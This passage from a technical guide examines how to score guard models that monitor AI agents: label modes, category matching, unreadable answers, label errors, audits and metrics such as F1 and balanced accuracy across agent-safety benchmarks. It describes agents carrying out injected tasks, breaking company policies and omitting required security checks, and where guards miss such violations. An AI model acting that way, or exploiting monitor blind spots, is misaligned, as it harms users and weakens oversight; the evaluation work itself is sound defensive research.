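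The ranking also changes with the mode. TS-Guard has the highest F1 on all three parts in strict mode, which Mou and colleagues report in their main results, but on only one part in loose mode. The F1 scores below are theirs, except for the ASB figures for Qwen3-8B and Llama Guard 3, which are calculated from accuracy and recall.

| Guard, loose mode | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
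| GPT-4o with a prompt | 63.9 | 51.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 47.2 | 40.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.1 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 58.9 |
| TS-Guard | 55.9 | 77.4 | 68.3 |

Whether to use strict or loose labels depends on what the guard is meant to stop. Strict labels suit a guard that should stop anything done in service of a harmful request, including an innocent-looking search, while loose labels suit one that should interrupt only seriously harmful calls. How to count the guard's middle rating is a separate choice, which depends on what the surrounding software would do with it. If a middle rating blocks the call, it counts as a flag, regardless of the benchmark's labels. An evaluator can therefore sensibly combine strict labels with a loose reading of the guard, or the reverse.

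A third option is to keep all three levels and require an exact match. This gives TS-Guard an accuracy of 81.1% on AgentDojo, because its middle ratings count as wrong whatever the label is. Exact matching is useful for checking whether a guard's ratings match the template's definitions, but less useful for predicting what the guard will block.

Each run in the safety part of ASSEBench has both a strict and a lenient human label. According to Weng and colleagues, the two labels differ on about 10% of runs, so an evaluator who reports an ASSEBench score has to say which set it uses.

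### When the categories have to match

A guard can correctly call a run unsafe for the wrong reason. GuardZoo, a benchmark by Mo and colleagues, tests for this by requiring the guard to name every category that applies to an unsafe sample. It combines 32,460 samples from nine datasets, with about 8% of the samples coming from agent benchmarks. The unsafe samples are sorted into 15 categories, and 35% of them belong to more than one.

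Micro F1 pools the decisions for all categories before calculating F1, so common categories dominate the score. Macro F1 calculates F1 for each category and takes the unweighted average, so a category that the guard never names correctly contributes a zero, however rare it is.

| Guard | Safe/unsafe F1, as released | Macro category F1, as released | Safe/unsafe F1, fine-tuned | Macro category F1, fine-tuned |
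| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.87 | 3.86 | 90.46 | 68.80 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.23 | 26.63 | 91.26 | 70.54 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.61 | 40.79 | 90.88 | 69.66 |

A macro F1 of 3.86 is lower than the 6.67 a guard would score by handling one of the 15 categories perfectly and missing the other 14. Since the model separates safe from unsafe samples moderately well, a mismatch between its own list of hazards and GuardZoo's categories is a more plausible explanation than a near-total inability to identify what is wrong with the unsafe samples. Mo and colleagues similarly point to the difficulty of applying existing guards to a new set of categories without training.

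Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on GuardZoo's own training data raised its category score to 68.80, which fits that explanation. But the fine-tuned model scored only 28.93 on samples from two source datasets that Mo and colleagues had held out, so learning the category names hadn't given it definitions that worked on new data.

An evaluator who wants category scores from a released guard should map the guard's categories to the benchmark's and list those with no counterpart. The results should report violations in unmatched benchmark categories separately, because the guard may still flag some of them but has no correct category to assign.

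Many guards, including the basic version of AgentDoG, return no category. TS-Guard's prompt lists nine kinds of risk for reference, but its required output doesn't include a category. These guards can be scored only on their safe/unsafe verdicts, and giving them zero for categories would be misleading. ShieldGemma may need one prompt per principle, with a flag if any answer is "Yes". In that case, false alarms accumulate across principles as they do across calls.

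### Unreadable answers and refusals

A guard sometimes returns output that the evaluator's program can't read as a verdict. Weng and colleagues asked for a short structured answer in JSON, a standard data format, and allowed two retries. Gemini 3 Flash still failed so often that they had to drop 55 of its 300 runs. In the remaining 245 runs, 153 of the 735 comparisons between the original and a reworded policy had no readable answer for the reworded version. The 7.6% excess in the table above leaves those comparisons out, and counting each as a changed verdict would raise it to 26.6%.

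The same problem affects ordinary scoring. In an invented benchmark with 100 violations and 100 safe items, the guard gives an unreadable answer to 10 of each. It flags 72 of the remaining 90 violations and 9 of the remaining 90 safe items.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 80% | 10% |
| Count them as safe | 72% | 9% |
| Count them as flags | 82% | 19% |
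| Count them as errors | 72% | 19% |

The main score should treat an unreadable answer as the deployed system would. The answer counts as safe if the system lets a call through when it gets no verdict, and as a flag if the system blocks the call. Leaving unreadable answers out would score a guard that always gives a readable answer, which isn't the guard under test. Counting them all as errors doesn't match any real system, but it gives a useful worst case.

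Some answers are unreadable because of faults in the evaluator's program. For example, a search for "safe" also matches "unsafe". Forcing the model to use a fixed format can help where the provider supports it, but Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting and still returned ordinary prose.

A general-purpose model asked to judge a harmful run may refuse to discuss it. A refusal doesn't reliably show that the model noticed a violation, because it might also refuse to discuss a safe run on a sensitive subject. But if refusals are concentrated among the violations, leaving them out removes some of the most obviously harmful items from the test. The evaluator should count refusals separately for violations and safe items, then score them by what the deployed system would do when the guard refuses. Qwen3Guard's output includes a line about refusals, which refers to the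 assistant it is judging. A program that reads this line as the guard's own refusal will discard valid verdicts.

### Violations by omission

The violations so far have all been things the agent did, but an agent can also break a policy by failing to do something. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "obligation" for a required safety action that the agent hasn't performed. In one of its examples, an agent adds a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. None of the agent's actions is forbidden, and the new feature passes its tests, but the agent never adds a check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login keeps working after it should have stopped.

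Such failures may be common in programming work. Feng and colleagues examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark of coding tasks with security tests, and counted only runs whose code did what the user wanted.

| Agent's model | Runs that failed the security tests | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
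| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

A run can have both kinds of failure. On the GLM-5.3 runs, a guard that found every forbidden action and nothing else would catch only 37% of the insecure runs (30.0 ÷ 80.8). If the benchmark counts omissions but the guard's policy contains only prohibitions, the guard's recall can exceed 37% only if some of its false alarms happen to fall in runs that are insecure because of omissions. A language model sorted the failures into the two kinds, so the exact split is uncertain.

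Omissions also conflict with the rule that a run is unsafe if and only if some step in it is unsafe. Suppose company policy requires the agent in the example run to report suspected attacks to the user. The agent ignores the planted order, emails Sarah and sets the reminder, but never reports the planted order. Every call is safe, yet the run breaks the policy. A guard that checks proposed calls has nothing to flag, because the agent could still make the report at any point before the run ends. One solution is to treat stopping as an action. The agent's final message then becomes the violating step, and a guard could hold it back until the agent has done what the policy requires.

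Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench to test whether models can identify required actions that an agent didn't take. It has 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations and 120 without, all from coding and terminal work. The model reads the finished run and lists each missing action. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 14 existing models, found 49.0% of the missing actions, and none of the 14 got the complete list right more than 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues also trained a guard on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.5% of the missing actions and got the complete list right 21.7% of the time.

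Because the answers are text, somebody also has to decide whether each one matches its label, and those figures depend on that decision. For example, the label may be that the agent should have deleted a decrypted file, while the guard's answer is that the agent left customer data exposed. Strict matching penalises guards for describing the danger without naming the remedy, but loosening it rewards vague warnings.

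### Mapping choices to report

Anyone who wants to recompute a score, or set it beside another, needs to know:

- which policy each guard received, in full, and whether it was the guard's own, the benchmark's or one written for the test;
- which reference labels count as violations, with the number of items in each class before and after the conversion;
- which of the guard's answers count as flags, including any middle rating;
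- which items the evaluator or the benchmark's builders left out, and why;
- whether a correct verdict also needs the right category, and how the two lists of categories correspond;
- how many answers were unreadable and how many were refusals, counted separately for violations and safe items, and how the evaluator scored them;
- whether a missing action can be a violation, which step carries the label, and what counts as a match when the guard describes it in its own words.

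## How far the labels can be trusted

Even when a guard and a benchmark use the same definition of a violation, the benchmark's label for a run can be wrong, and a guard that judges the run correctly then loses a point. How often labels are wrong depends largely on their source, which may be a program that inspects the outcome, the script that generated the test case, a panel of language models, or a person. Most benchmarks combine several of these.

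### Programs that check the outcome

A program can label a run by inspecting what the agent did to the simulated software. *Agent Safety From Within* counts a run in the AgentDojo environment as unsafe when the agent carried out the injected task. This kind of check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

The check covers only the outcome its author had in mind. In the example run, it would look for an email to the outside address. If the agent tried to send that email and the mail server rejected it, the injected task would be incomplete and the run would probably count as safe, although many people would call the attempt a violation. The check would also miss an unrelated mistake, such as deleting the lunch appointment.

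Programs that test written rules have a similar limitation. Shang and colleagues wrote checks for ten families of policy, including one that requires approval for operations above a set amount. That check looks for a value in the call's approval field, so it can't verify that a second person approved the operation.

The program also returned "unknown" for 275 of the 3,311 records that Shang and colleagues released for training and development. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same records and agreed with the program on 2,845 of the other 3,036. In 180 of the 191 disagreements, the program found a violation and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened in the other 11. Nobody has settled all the disagreements, so it isn't clear which labeller is better. Using Sonnet's labels would turn 180 of the program's 1,095 violations into safe calls.

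### Labels that come with the test case

Some benchmark builders decide the label before any agent has run. PhantomPolicy, Wu and Gong's benchmark of office tasks, has 60 cases in which carrying out the request would break a company policy and 60 in which it wouldn't. Three annotators reviewed every case, but agents' behaviour doesn't always match the label.

Wu and Gong read 600 runs and changed 32 labels. In 14 of those 32 runs, the agent avoided the planned violation, and in the other 18 it committed a violation in a case meant to be safe. These errors nearly cancelled out, raising the total number of violations only from 300 to 304, so checking the class totals would have revealed almost nothing.

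The error rate also depends on the agents. In those runs, the prompt told them to be proactive and get things done. Wu and Gong then collected another 600 runs with general policy rules in the prompt and reviewed those by hand too. The counts below sum their results for five models.

| Agents' prompt | Planned violations that didn't happen | Violations in safe cases | Case labels that don't fit the run |
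| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get things done | 14 of 300 | 18 of 300 | 32 of 600 (5.3%) |
| With policy rules added | 178 of 300 | 17 of 300 | 195 of 600 (32.5%) |

Only 122 of the 300 planned violations in the second set happened. If Wu and Gong had kept the case labels for that set, a guard that judged every run perfectly would have had a recall of 40.7%. Case labels become less reliable as agents become better behaved.

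The labels can also hide a guard's worst errors. Wu and Gong tested Sentinel, a rule-based program that checks each action against a company's records. In the first set of runs, Sentinel blocked 262 of the 286 violations that the cases were designed to produce, but only 5 of the 18 unplanned ones. Under the original labels, its failure to block the other 13 would have counted as correct verdicts.

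ATBench avoids most of this problem because its pipeline also writes the agent's side of the conversation, so the agent nearly always behaves as planned. However, this means no real agent produced the runs.

### Panels of language models

*AgentDoG* describes using four models (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) to label the 500-run version of ATBench. Each model voted safe or unsafe on every run. The majority vote became the label, and people broke ties.

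The models were unanimous on 273 runs and split on 227. Two expert annotators independently checked each split run, and a third settled disagreements. Annotators also checked a random 20% of the unanimous runs, or about 55, and confirmed all their labels.

A unanimous vote is stronger evidence if the models make mistakes independently. If each model were wrong about 14% of the time, independently of the others, all four would agree on roughly 273 of 500 runs, and the expected number of runs on which all four were wrong would be about 0.2. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, and these four also received the same instructions, which define an unsafe run by what the agent does. All four might therefore label a run safe when the agent's only fault was failing to report an attack.

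The spot check is too small to rule out errors of this kind. If 13 of the 273 unanimous labels were wrong, a random sample of 55 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

### Human review

Human review is often the last step. After automatic filtering, five members of the team behind the current ATBench reviewed all 1,000 runs. Two people read each run, and a third settled any disagreement. Li and colleagues report that the reviewers changed 5 safe/unsafe labels, 4 from unsafe to safe and 1 from safe to unsafe. The reviewers also made 165 corrections to the detailed labels (where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed) across 129 of the unsafe runs.

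The reviewers behind the 0.5% error rate could see the existing labels and had to decide whether the run supported each one, which makes it easy to let a doubtful label stand. In a separate study by Li and colleagues, three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the audited labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent failed. The full audit had changed just 13.5% of the labels for how the agent failed (67 of 497). The gap may partly reflect reviewers deferring to the existing labels, although Li and colleagues point to categories with similar meanings. The 50-run study included no safe runs, so it couldn't test the safe/unsafe labels.

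In a follow-up check of their own test sets, Shang and colleagues had a reviewer judge 100 runs without seeing the labels. Half of the runs were labelled violations, and the reviewer's judgments matched 98 of the 100 labels.

The 98% figure measures how often one reviewer agreed with the existing labels. Shang and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of labels that are correct. The reviewer and the label can both be wrong about the same run. Nobody settled the two disagreements, both over runs that the benchmark counts as violations and the reviewer considered compliant.

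The sample also came from heavily filtered runs. Shang and colleagues started with 2,160 candidates, and strict program checks removed 643. One person then reviewed each remaining label, and the team discarded the cases that failed instead of correcting them. After balancing the classes, they had 1,374 runs. The 98% therefore applies to fairly clear-cut cases, while a guard in use also has to classify unclear ones.

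### Violations that the guard couldn't have seen

A correct label can still be an unfair test of the guard, as with the policy-invisible violations described earlier. In one PhantomPolicy case, the agent shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one file in it is restricted to HR and management.

If two runs look identical to a guard but have different labels, the guard can't get both right. Flagging both only replaces a missed violation with a false alarm. A miss on such a run should count in an estimate of how much harm gets through, because the violation still happened (for example, a file reached someone who shouldn't have it), but it shouldn't count in a measure of how well the guard classifies runs.

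But an evaluator can't excuse every miss on PhantomPolicy this way. Wu and Gong also tried a simple text filter that looks for sums of money, words such as "salary" and similar clues. It caught 122 of the 304 violations and raised 5 false alarms, so a fair number of these supposedly invisible violations left traces in the text. Sentinel, which could look up the hidden facts, caught 267.

To find out which misses are excusable, the evaluator can show a person exactly the input the guard received, without the label, and ask whether it's enough to decide if there was a violation. The person also has to review the violations the guard caught, because some of those may have been lucky guesses, and removing undecidable cases only from the misses would inflate recall. The evaluator can then report recall on all violations and, separately, on those that can be recognised from the input.

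Giving the guard access to more records helps only if the records are complete. In a separate test, Wu and Gong randomly removed half of the people, documents and other entries from Sentinel's records, and its average recall fell from 100% to 51.6%.

### How label errors change the score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 calls, 50 of which are real violations, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. One of the 50 violations gets the label "safe", and 19 of the 950 safe calls get the label "violation". The set now has 68 labelled violations, of which 49 are real.

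A perfect guard flags the 50 real violations and nothing else. Scored against the labels, it gets

recall = 49 ÷ 68 = 72%

precision = 49 ÷ 50 = 98%.

Precision here is the share of the guard's flags that the labels confirm. The guard made no mistakes, but it appears to have missed more than a quarter of the violations because 2% of the labels are wrong.

Rare violations make the problem severe because there are so many more safe calls to mislabel. In this set, safe calls outnumber violations by 19 to 1, so the same error rate produces 19 times as many wrong labels among them. All of those end up in the violation class, which has only 50 real members. If v is the share of items that are real violations and e is the share of labels that are wrong, then for a perfect guard

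measured recall = v(1 − e) ÷ [v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e]

measured precision = 1 − e.

With 2% of the labels wrong, the results are:

| Real violations per 1,000 calls | Labelled violations | Labelled violations that are really safe | Recall of a perfect guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 116 | 18 | 84% |
| 50 | 68 | 19 | 72% |
| 10 | about 30 | about 20 | 33% |

A few wrong labels are therefore tolerable in a balanced benchmark such as ATBench, but not in a sample of a company's ordinary agent traffic, even if equally careful people label it.

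Real label errors are rarely symmetrical, and their direction affects measured recall. In the set of 1,000, the perfect guard's recall would be 100% if the only error were the violation labelled "safe", but 72% if the only errors were the 19 safe calls labelled "violation". When violations are rare, the labelled violations are the first thing to check. In this example, reading those 68 calls would find 19 of the 20 wrong labels.

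### When the guard shares the labeller's mistakes

The calculation assumes that the guard's verdicts are unrelated to the label errors. A guard that made exactly the same 20 mistakes as the labeller would match every label and score 100% on both recall and precision, well ahead of the perfect guard. But 19 of its 68 flags would be false alarms, so its real precision would be 72%.

One danger is circular labelling, where the model that labelled the test also trained the guard, is itself under test, or closely resembles the model under test. Shang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to propose the tool calls, write the guard's training answers and propose the test labels. A person and a program then checked the test labels, but Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still aren't independent of Sonnet.

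Another version of the guard, trained on the program's labels, gives a rough idea of how much the circularity matters. On the main test of 1,070 runs, the guard that learned from Sonnet made 84 errors and the one that learned from the program made 96. On a second test of 304 runs, each made 21. Any advantage from sharing a labeller with the test looks small here, although the two guards also learned from different examples.

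GPT-5.2's position in *AgentDoG* is more awkward because it both voted on the labels and was tested against them, with the 97.6% recall mentioned earlier. When all four models on the panel agreed, the label would have been the same without GPT-5.2's vote. But whenever it disagreed with the other three, the run went to human reviewers, who could correct the label in its favour. When a guard outside the panel, such as Llama Guard 3, disagreed with a unanimous label, the label was checked only if the run fell in the 20% spot check.

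A guard can also learn patterns specific to a benchmark from similar training data. The simplest detector in *Agent Safety From Within* scored 93.5 on ATBench when its training data included other ATBench runs, but 59.8 when it was trained only on other benchmarks. Each score is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for safe runs. The detector trained on ATBench runs may have learned ATBench's definition of a violation, which is legitimate, or some quirk in how ATBench's pipeline writes safe and unsafe runs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. AgentDoG may have a similar advantage, since its training runs came from the same kind of pipeline.

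Some labels can be predicted from features that have nothing to do with safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined MSSBench, a benchmark of questions about photographs. On its chat portion, a rule based only on image size matched 82.3% of the labels, which tied or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. An evaluator can check agent benchmarks in the same way, by trying to predict the label from the length of the run or the number of calls. If the predictions are much better than chance, a guard may be using the same shortcut.

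### Auditing a sample

An audit should include a random sample of the whole test set, because this gives an unbiased estimate of how many labels are wrong. But random sampling is a slow way to find the wrong labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong, 100 randomly chosen calls will contain about two errors. Checking calls where the guard and the label disagree is much faster, since one of the two must be wrong.

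Reviewing only the disagreements biases the result in the guard's favour. When a reviewer changes the label on a disagreement, one of the guard's errors becomes a correct verdict. When the guard and the label agree on a wrong verdict, nobody reviews the item, and the guard's verdict still counts as correct.

The same 1,000 calls and 20 wrong labels can show the size of the bias. Suppose a guard catches 40 of the 50 real violations and wrongly flags 19 safe calls, making 29 errors in total. Ten of those false alarms are mislabelled "violation", and one of the missed violations is mislabelled "safe". The guard then disagrees with the labels on 27 calls.

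| Labels used for scoring | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 74% | 85% |
| After correcting the disagreements | 85% | 85% |
| After correcting every label | 80% | 68% |

Reviewing the disagreements corrects nine labels, all in the guard's favour. The other 11 wrong labels remain because the guard agrees with them, so in each case a mistake by the guard is scored as correct. The guard's measured recall was too low with the original labels and is too high after this partial audit, which also leaves its precision inflated.

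The remedy is to review some of the agreements as well. In this example, the guard and the labels agree on 50 flags, which is few enough to check them all and would expose the ten hidden false alarms. They also agree that 923 calls are safe, which is too many to check in full, so a reviewer would read a random sample. If the reviewer reads 200 of them and finds one violation, the estimate for the full group is about 4.6 missed violations (923 ÷ 200). A single violation in the sample can therefore change the recall estimate a lot, so the sample needs to be large when violations are rare.

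An audit that compares several guards should cover every item where any guard disagrees with the label, plus a sample of the rest, and every guard should then be rescored with the corrected labels. Otherwise, the guard whose disagreements were reviewed gains an advantage over the others.

The reviewers shouldn't see the labels or the guards' verdicts, and the evaluator should mix items where the two agree with items where they disagree, so that reviewers can't guess which is which. Each reviewer should judge an item twice against the written policy, first from the guard's input alone, with "can't tell" allowed as an answer, and then from the full record. The first judgement identifies violations that the guard couldn't have recognised, and the second tests the label. At least two people should review each item, with a third to decide when they disagree. The evaluator should report how many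 labels changed in each direction, how many items the audit discarded, and the guard's score before and after the corrections.

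## Scores built from the four counts

Once the evaluator has settled the unit, the definitions and the labels, testing a guard produces four counts. The common scores combine these counts in different ways. In an invented test of 1,000 calls, 50 are violations. The guard flags 40 of the violations (true positives, TP) and misses 10 (false negatives, FN). It also flags 57 of the 950 safe calls (false positives, FP) and passes the other 893 (true negatives, TN).

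| Score | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all items | 933 ÷ 1,000 = 0.933 |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 57 ÷ 950 = 0.06 |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 40 ÷ 97 = 0.41 |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 80 ÷ 147 = 0.54 |
| Macro F1 | mean of F1 for violations and F1 for safe items | (0.54 + 0.96) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |
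| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) ÷ 2 | (0.80 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 0.87 |
| Youden's J | recall − false-positive rate | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average does. The F1 for safe items uses the same formula with TN in place of TP. Youden's J is 1 for a perfect guard, 0 for one that flags safe items and violations at the same rate, and negative for one that flags safe items at a higher rate.

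Some papers call recall sensitivity, true-positive rate or "unsafe accuracy", and *DreamGuard* (2026) calls it the Safety Rate when the items are whole runs. "F1" can mean either F1 for violations or macro F1. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports a "source-specific F1", which is macro F1 on one source of data and F1 for violations on the others. In the example, the same verdicts would score 0.75 under one definition and 0.54 under the other.

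### Which scores change with prevalence

Suppose the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks three sets of 1,000 calls with different numbers of violations.

| | 50 violations | 500 violations | 900 violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TP / FN / FP / TN | 40 / 10 / 57 / 893 | 400 / 100 / 30 / 470 | 720 / 180 / 6 / 94 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
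| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The guard hasn't changed, but its F1 rises by 32 points between the first set and the second while its accuracy falls by six. Recall depends only on the violations and the false-positive rate only on the safe items, so changing the mix affects neither. Precision and F1 combine counts from both classes. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

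precision = pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)f]

F1 = 2pr ÷ [pr + p + (1 − p)f].

Rare violations can therefore make F1 very low. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in agents' runs, has a test set of 300 items with only 25 anomalies. In one set-up, the general-purpose model MiniMax-M3 had a recall of 0.72, a precision of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.30. These figures imply that it caught 18 anomalies and raised 76 false alarms among the 275 normal items. A model with the same two error rates would get an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced set, although it would still flag 28% of normal items, which is a high rate of false alarms.

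Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HINTBench with real verdicts. Their main test of whole-run verdicts used 400 violating runs and 136 safe ones. They then drew 136 of the violating runs at random to balance the classes, repeated the draw five times and averaged the scores.

| Model | Accuracy, main set | Accuracy, balanced | F1, main set | F1, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
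| AgentDoG (Qwen version) | 73.3% | 51.8% | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 31.0% | 51.0% | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.4% | 84.0% | 88.2 | 83.8 |

On the main set, AgentDoG's accuracy is more than twice Llama Guard's. On the balanced set, they are within a point of each other and barely better than chance. In the main set, AgentDoG flagged 383 of the 400 violating runs and 126 of the 136 safe ones, while Llama Guard flagged 42 violating runs and 12 safe ones. Neither model distinguished violating runs from safe ones, but AgentDoG scored higher on the main set because it flagged nearly everything and three-quarters of the runs were violations.

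### The always-flag baseline

A guard that flags every item catches all the violations, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the prevalence p, because that is the share of flagged items that are violations. Its F1 is therefore

F1 of always flagging = 2p ÷ (1 + p).

A guard that flags every item gets an F1 of 0.10 at 5% prevalence, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. A guard that flags a random share q of items gets about 2pq ÷ (p + q), where p is the prevalence. This increases with q, so flagging everything gives the highest F1 a guard can expect without reading the items.

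In the set with 900 violations, the example guard's 0.89 is below the always-flag baseline of 0.95. Rearranging the formulas shows that a guard beats the baseline only if

r > p + (1 − p)f.

The example guard fails this test when prevalence is above 79%. Even a guard that never raises a false alarm needs a recall higher than the prevalence to pass.

On HINTBench's main set, a guard that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.855. All six specialised guards that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower. AgentDoG came closest with 0.843, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. Opus caught 303 of the 400 violating runs and wrongly flagged 16 of the 136 safe ones, while AgentDoG wrongly flagged 126. F1 doesn't show this difference between the two models, but balanced accuracy does, at 0.82 for Opus and 0.52 for AgentDoG.

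The baseline matters on nearly balanced sets too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 21 models on a version of R-Judge in which 52.7% of the 571 runs are violations. Flagging every run scores 0.690, higher than five of the models, although all five could distinguish violations from safe runs to some degree. o3-mini flagged 3% of the safe runs and scored 0.702. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 96% of the safe runs, also scored about 0.70.

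Averaging F1 over several benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 systems by their average F1 on six benchmarks. One was the paper's own guard, also called RePolicy, which chooses a policy from a library before judging the run. The baselines below are calculated from the number of violating and safe runs in each set.

| Benchmark | Violations | Always flag | AgentDoG-4B | RePolicy-4B |
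| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench | 50.0% | 66.67 | 87.93 | 99.40 |
| ASSEBench | 54.6% | 70.64 | 82.85 | 88.11 |
| R-Judge | 56.5% | 72.22 | 80.24 | 82.17 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65.4% | 79.08 | 48.99 | 62.79 |
| HINTBench | 82.2% | 90.25 | 90.25 | 97.23 |
| AgentHazard | 100% | 100.00 | 87.87 | 99.20 |
| Average | | 79.81 | 79.69 | 88.15 |

A guard that flags every run would outrank 16 of the 19 outside systems, including all nine specialised guards, though RePolicy scores well above it. AgentHazard affects this comparison heavily because it contains no safe runs, so flagging everything earns a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentHazard can't measure false alarms. Without it, the average for flagging every run falls to 75.77, and AgentDoG moves ahead with 78.05.

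On OpenAgentSafety, none of the 20 systems reached the baseline of 79.08. A system that scores below the baseline can still be useful. For example, a guard that catches half the violations would fall short even if it raised no false alarms. RePolicy's score of 62.79 could reflect a recall anywhere from about 46% to 70%, depending on how many of the 100 safe runs it flagged. Readers need the counts to work out the actual recall.

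Recall alone is even easier to inflate. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports only recall for its anomaly detector on two outside test sets, because they consist mostly of anomalies and missing one is riskier than raising a false alarm. The detector's recall was 0.86 on one set and 0.92 on the other, but flagging everything would give 1.00 on both.

When violations are rare, accuracy is instead higher for a guard that flags nothing. Such a guard would score 0.95 in the original example, compared with 0.933 for the guard that caught 40 of the 50 violations.

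### The case for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a guard that flags everything and for one that flags nothing, however common violations are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as the main score for choosing a judge, meaning a classifier that labels models' responses so that evaluators can compare how often different models break a rule.

They want a score that doesn't depend on prevalence, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and reflects errors on both classes. F1 fails all three tests, partly because it leaves out true negatives. Accuracy fails the first. Balanced accuracy passes them all, as does Youden's J, which always ranks judges in the same order. (Kappa, MCC and AC1, which correct for chance agreement, raise separate issues.)

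Their main argument comes from what happens when a judge estimates how often a model commits violations. If the true rate is x, the judge flags a share

y = rx + f(1 − x).

For two models whose true rates differ by Δx, the measured difference is therefore

Δy = (r − f)Δx = J × Δx.

When the judge is imperfect, the measured difference between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J. The guard in the running example has a J of 0.74. If one model commits violations in 5% of its calls and another in 10%, the guard will flag 9.7% and 13.4% of their calls, so it measures the true gap of 5 points as 3.7 points.

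Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Safe responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but Judge A has the higher J and so preserves more of the true difference between models. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge and that the other three scores rank the two in the wrong order.

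They also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Selecting judges by balanced accuracy identified the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

### How far the argument goes

The simulation shows that F1 is bad at weeding out hopeless judges, but it is weak evidence about choosing between two decent guards whose error rates differ by a few points. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. On average, half of the judges therefore flag safe responses at a higher rate than violations, and few people would consider using such a judge.

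The argument from J also leaves out sampling noise. A judge with a high false-positive rate produces noisier estimates when violations are rare, which can cancel the benefit of a higher J. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 2% and 4%, and each judge labels 1,000 responses from each model.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected measured gap | 1.23 points | 0.98 points |
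| Standard error of the gap | 1.65 points | 1.28 points |
| Chance of ranking the models correctly | about 77% | about 78% |

Judge A measures a larger gap, but its estimates have a larger standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling. As a result, B is very slightly more likely to rank the models correctly. At violation rates around the 8.3% in the original case, A has a tiny advantage. So even for the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind, the two judges in their example are nearly tied.

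Prevalence independence also requires the guard's recall and false-positive rate to stay the same when the mix changes, which is realistic only if the violations and safe items are of the same kinds as before. Suppose somebody adds 9,000 obviously safe calls to the running example and the guard passes them all. Its false-positive rate falls from 6% to 0.6% and its balanced accuracy rises from 0.87 to 0.90, while its F1 stays at 0.54. F1 has the advantage here because easy true negatives can't inflate it.

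Error rates can change sharply between sets of runs. AgentDoG flagged 96% of HINTBench's violating synthetic runs and 93% of its safe ones. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 60 runs reconstructed from real office agents. The published scores imply that it flagged 17 of the 30 violating runs and 13 of the 30 safe ones. The sample is small, but both drops are far too large to be due to chance. Collot and colleagues list stable error rates among their method's assumptions.

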